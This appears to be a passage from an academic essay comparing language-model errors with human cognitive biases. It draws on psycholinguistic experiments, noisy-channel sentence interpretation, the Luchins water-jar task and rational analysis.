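Human patterns can also come directly from regularities in language. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran twelve psycholinguistic experiments on ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten and Vicuna in seven. In one experiment, the models completed sentences about a person with an invented name. ChatGPT used "she" or "her" 71% of the time for names like "Pelcra" and 25% for names like "Pelcrad". People make similar guesses, and in English, women's names end in vowels more often than men's, so a model that matches people on this test also matches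 the frequencies in text.

Tests designed for people can miss errors that people would be unlikely to make. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers. It got 46% right when the prompt used digits, but 17% when the prompt used words in alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD". In another test, GPT-4 applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula more accurately when the prompt began with a generic instruction to return an answer based on an input. No familiar human heuristic predicts either result. The effect of capitals is consistent with a model handling rare text badly, but the frequency explanation doesn't easily explain why the generic instruction helped either.

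McCoy and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias. Most model behaviour is human-like in some ways and not in others, so a researcher who asks whether a model is like a person can usually find the answer they expect. McCoy and colleagues recommend working out how the model behaves, using tests based on its training, before comparing it with people.

Heuristic accounts of human judgment also predict that distraction makes errors worse. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this prediction in which models answered questions about implausible sentences, either alone or together with arithmetic. When the correct answer was "yes", the arithmetic made every model misread more of the implausible sentences as plausible.

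These errors look like a shortcut taken under load, but the same errors would occur if the arithmetic weakened the model's representation of the exact words, giving a prior for plausible meanings more influence.

### People also favour what is frequent

Comparing models with people is harder still because people also rely on priors. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, proposed that readers allow for mistakes in what they read. Someone who reads "The mother gave the candle the daughter" may conclude that the writer left out "to". In this account, the probability of each possible intended sentence is proportional to

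P(intended sentence) × P(sentence as read | intended sentence)

This is the same product of prior and likelihood that McCoy and colleagues used for ciphers. Suppose people mean the sensible sentence 1,000 times as often as the absurd one, but leave out "to" only once in 1,000 sentences. The two readings are then about equally probable. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to how people answered in the 2013 study. They were correct about half the time on questions about such sentences and nearly always on questions about plausible ones, according to Bader and Meng (2025) in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*. They rarely reinterpreted sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which would take a larger change to repair.

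Bader and Meng's own experiments show an effect of frequency more directly. In German, the object can come first because the articles usually show who did what. In a collection of analysed German text, active sentences with the subject first were 6.8 times as common as those with the object first. Readers often reinterpreted implausible object-first sentences, which they could turn into the common type by swapping the articles, but seldom reinterpreted implausible subject-first ones. However, rarity alone doesn't explain the reinterpretations, because passive sentences were rarer still and readers mostly took them literally.

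Even for people, a prior is only one of the proposed explanations. Bader and Meng describe a rival account in which readers use a fast, "good enough" heuristic to work out a sentence's meaning. In a third account, readers understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question about it. Psychologists have therefore not settled which explanation is right for people, and researchers are now asking the same thing about models.

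A human prior also adapts to the situation. Gibson and colleagues found that people reinterpreted sentences more when errors seemed common and less when absurd sentences were common. McCoy and colleagues expect that people could largely ignore such a prior in tasks like decoding a cipher, where plausibility is irrelevant, but suspect that people, like language models, would still sometimes write "own" for "owl".

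A 1942 study by the psychologist Abraham Luchins offers a human counterpart to task frequency. Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. They first practised on problems that needed a long method, B − A − 2C, and many kept using it on later problems that A − C would also solve. With jars of 20, 45 and 5 litres, for example, both methods give 15 litres.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied how much practice 81 students got. The middle column shows how many used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it. The last column is for a problem that only the short method could solve.

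| Practice problems | Used the short method both times | Solved the problem that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups were small, but Crooks and McNeil assigned students at random, so practice itself must have caused the overall decline. The students resemble models that give the seven-crossing solution to a river puzzle that needs only one crossing. However, a single practice problem had a large effect, which is more like the effect of an example in a model's prompt than the slow build-up of frequencies in pretraining.

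### The problem and the procedure

The availability heuristic shows how frequency and a shortcut can both be part of one explanation. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Frequency explains why this usually works, since common things are easier to recall. But words are harder to recall by their third letter than by their first, so relying on recall leads people to underestimate how many have "k" as their third letter.

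In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson gave this way of thinking a general form, called rational analysis. He argued that a mind's goal, its environment and the limits on its computation define the problem it solves. McCoy and colleagues took their three-part description of a language model's problem from him. In a later version, resource-rational analysis, researchers work out which procedure a system should use, given how much computation each one takes. That procedure can be a heuristic, so calling something a heuristic doesn't mean that it is a poor solution.

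The same could be true of GPT-3's errors on bat-and-ball problems. The frequency of plain subtraction problems would explain why the network learned to subtract, and subtraction would explain why it answered $160 for the rice cooker.

This reconciliation is easy to propose and would fit almost any error. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between a procedure and its physical implementation. They also mention researchers who doubt that function explains every aspect of human behaviour. McCoy and colleagues likewise do not expect a model's training goal to explain all its properties.

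The two explanations still compete over particular errors. When GPT-4 answered "own" instead of "owl", we could predict the error from the prior alone, without assuming that the model had replaced a hard question with an easier one. When Jev chose the action with the highest average payoff in newly generated games, a shortcut predicted its choice, but the frequency of numbers did not.

### Whether a model can have a cognitive bias

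Some researchers deny that language models can have cognitive biases. Torrielli (2024), in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, argues that these biases come from cognitive processes such as perception, memory and problem-solving. On this view, language models lack these processes and only learn statistical patterns in text, so what looks like cognitive bias is language bias inherited from the training data.

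Part of this disagreement is about what "cognitive bias" means. If it means a systematic departure from a norm such as logic, a model has a bias whenever its answers systematically depart from that norm, whatever the cause. If it means a mental shortcut, the model must also use the shortcut. Researchers often use both meanings. Itzhak and colleagues, for instance, call cognitive biases "mental shortcuts" in their introduction and later define them as choices that deviate from rational decision-making. Their bias scores measure only these deviations.

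What a model computes is a factual question, and knowing how it was trained does not answer it. Ku and colleagues point out that a language model learns its algorithms in training rather than having them specified in advance. A network that can add will more easily predict the next token in a worked sum, so training on text can produce procedures that do more than reproduce familiar phrases. For example, the small models that Krestnikov trained applied a false algebra rule to new problems. Torrielli's argument includes no test that could rule out such procedures.

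Torrielli is right that a biased answer alone doesn't show that a model has a human-like process, but it doesn't show that all the model's biases come from language either. Ku and colleagues report that when language models predicted how people would choose between gambles, the predicted choices were much more rational than people's actual choices. If models had simply absorbed human choices from text, their predictions should have been closer.

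### People and models on the same tasks

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks in 2023, and they say that only a direct comparison could establish that the effects they found are not human-like. They suspect that people show most of these effects more weakly. For example, they suspect that the gap between common and rare tasks is smaller in people, partly because people have to perform such varied tasks.

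Later comparisons on other tasks partly support the claim that people handle unfamiliar material better than models do. Lewis and Mitchell found that altering the alphabet made models less accurate on simple analogies but did not affect people's accuracy. However, White and Arase found that native speakers also had more trouble with grammar when the words were rare. No published study appears to have given people the cipher, counting or sorting tasks with both common and rare answers or rules.

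Reading experiments allow a closer comparison, because researchers can check a model's probabilities against people's reading times for the same words. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reviews evidence that the two are closely related in ordinary text but diverge sharply for sentences that mislead the reader at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, "the deer" at first seems to be what the man hunted. For one such construction, GPT-2 gives the words that reveal the correct reading a probability about 16 times lower (about 4 bits) than in a clear version. But people slow down more than such probabilities predict, so word probability doesn't fully explain their difficulty with these sentences.

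A fair comparison also has to stop people from adapting during the experiment. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), each participant saw only one sentence, so nobody could get tired or learn what to expect. A model that receives each sentence in a new conversation is in much the same position.
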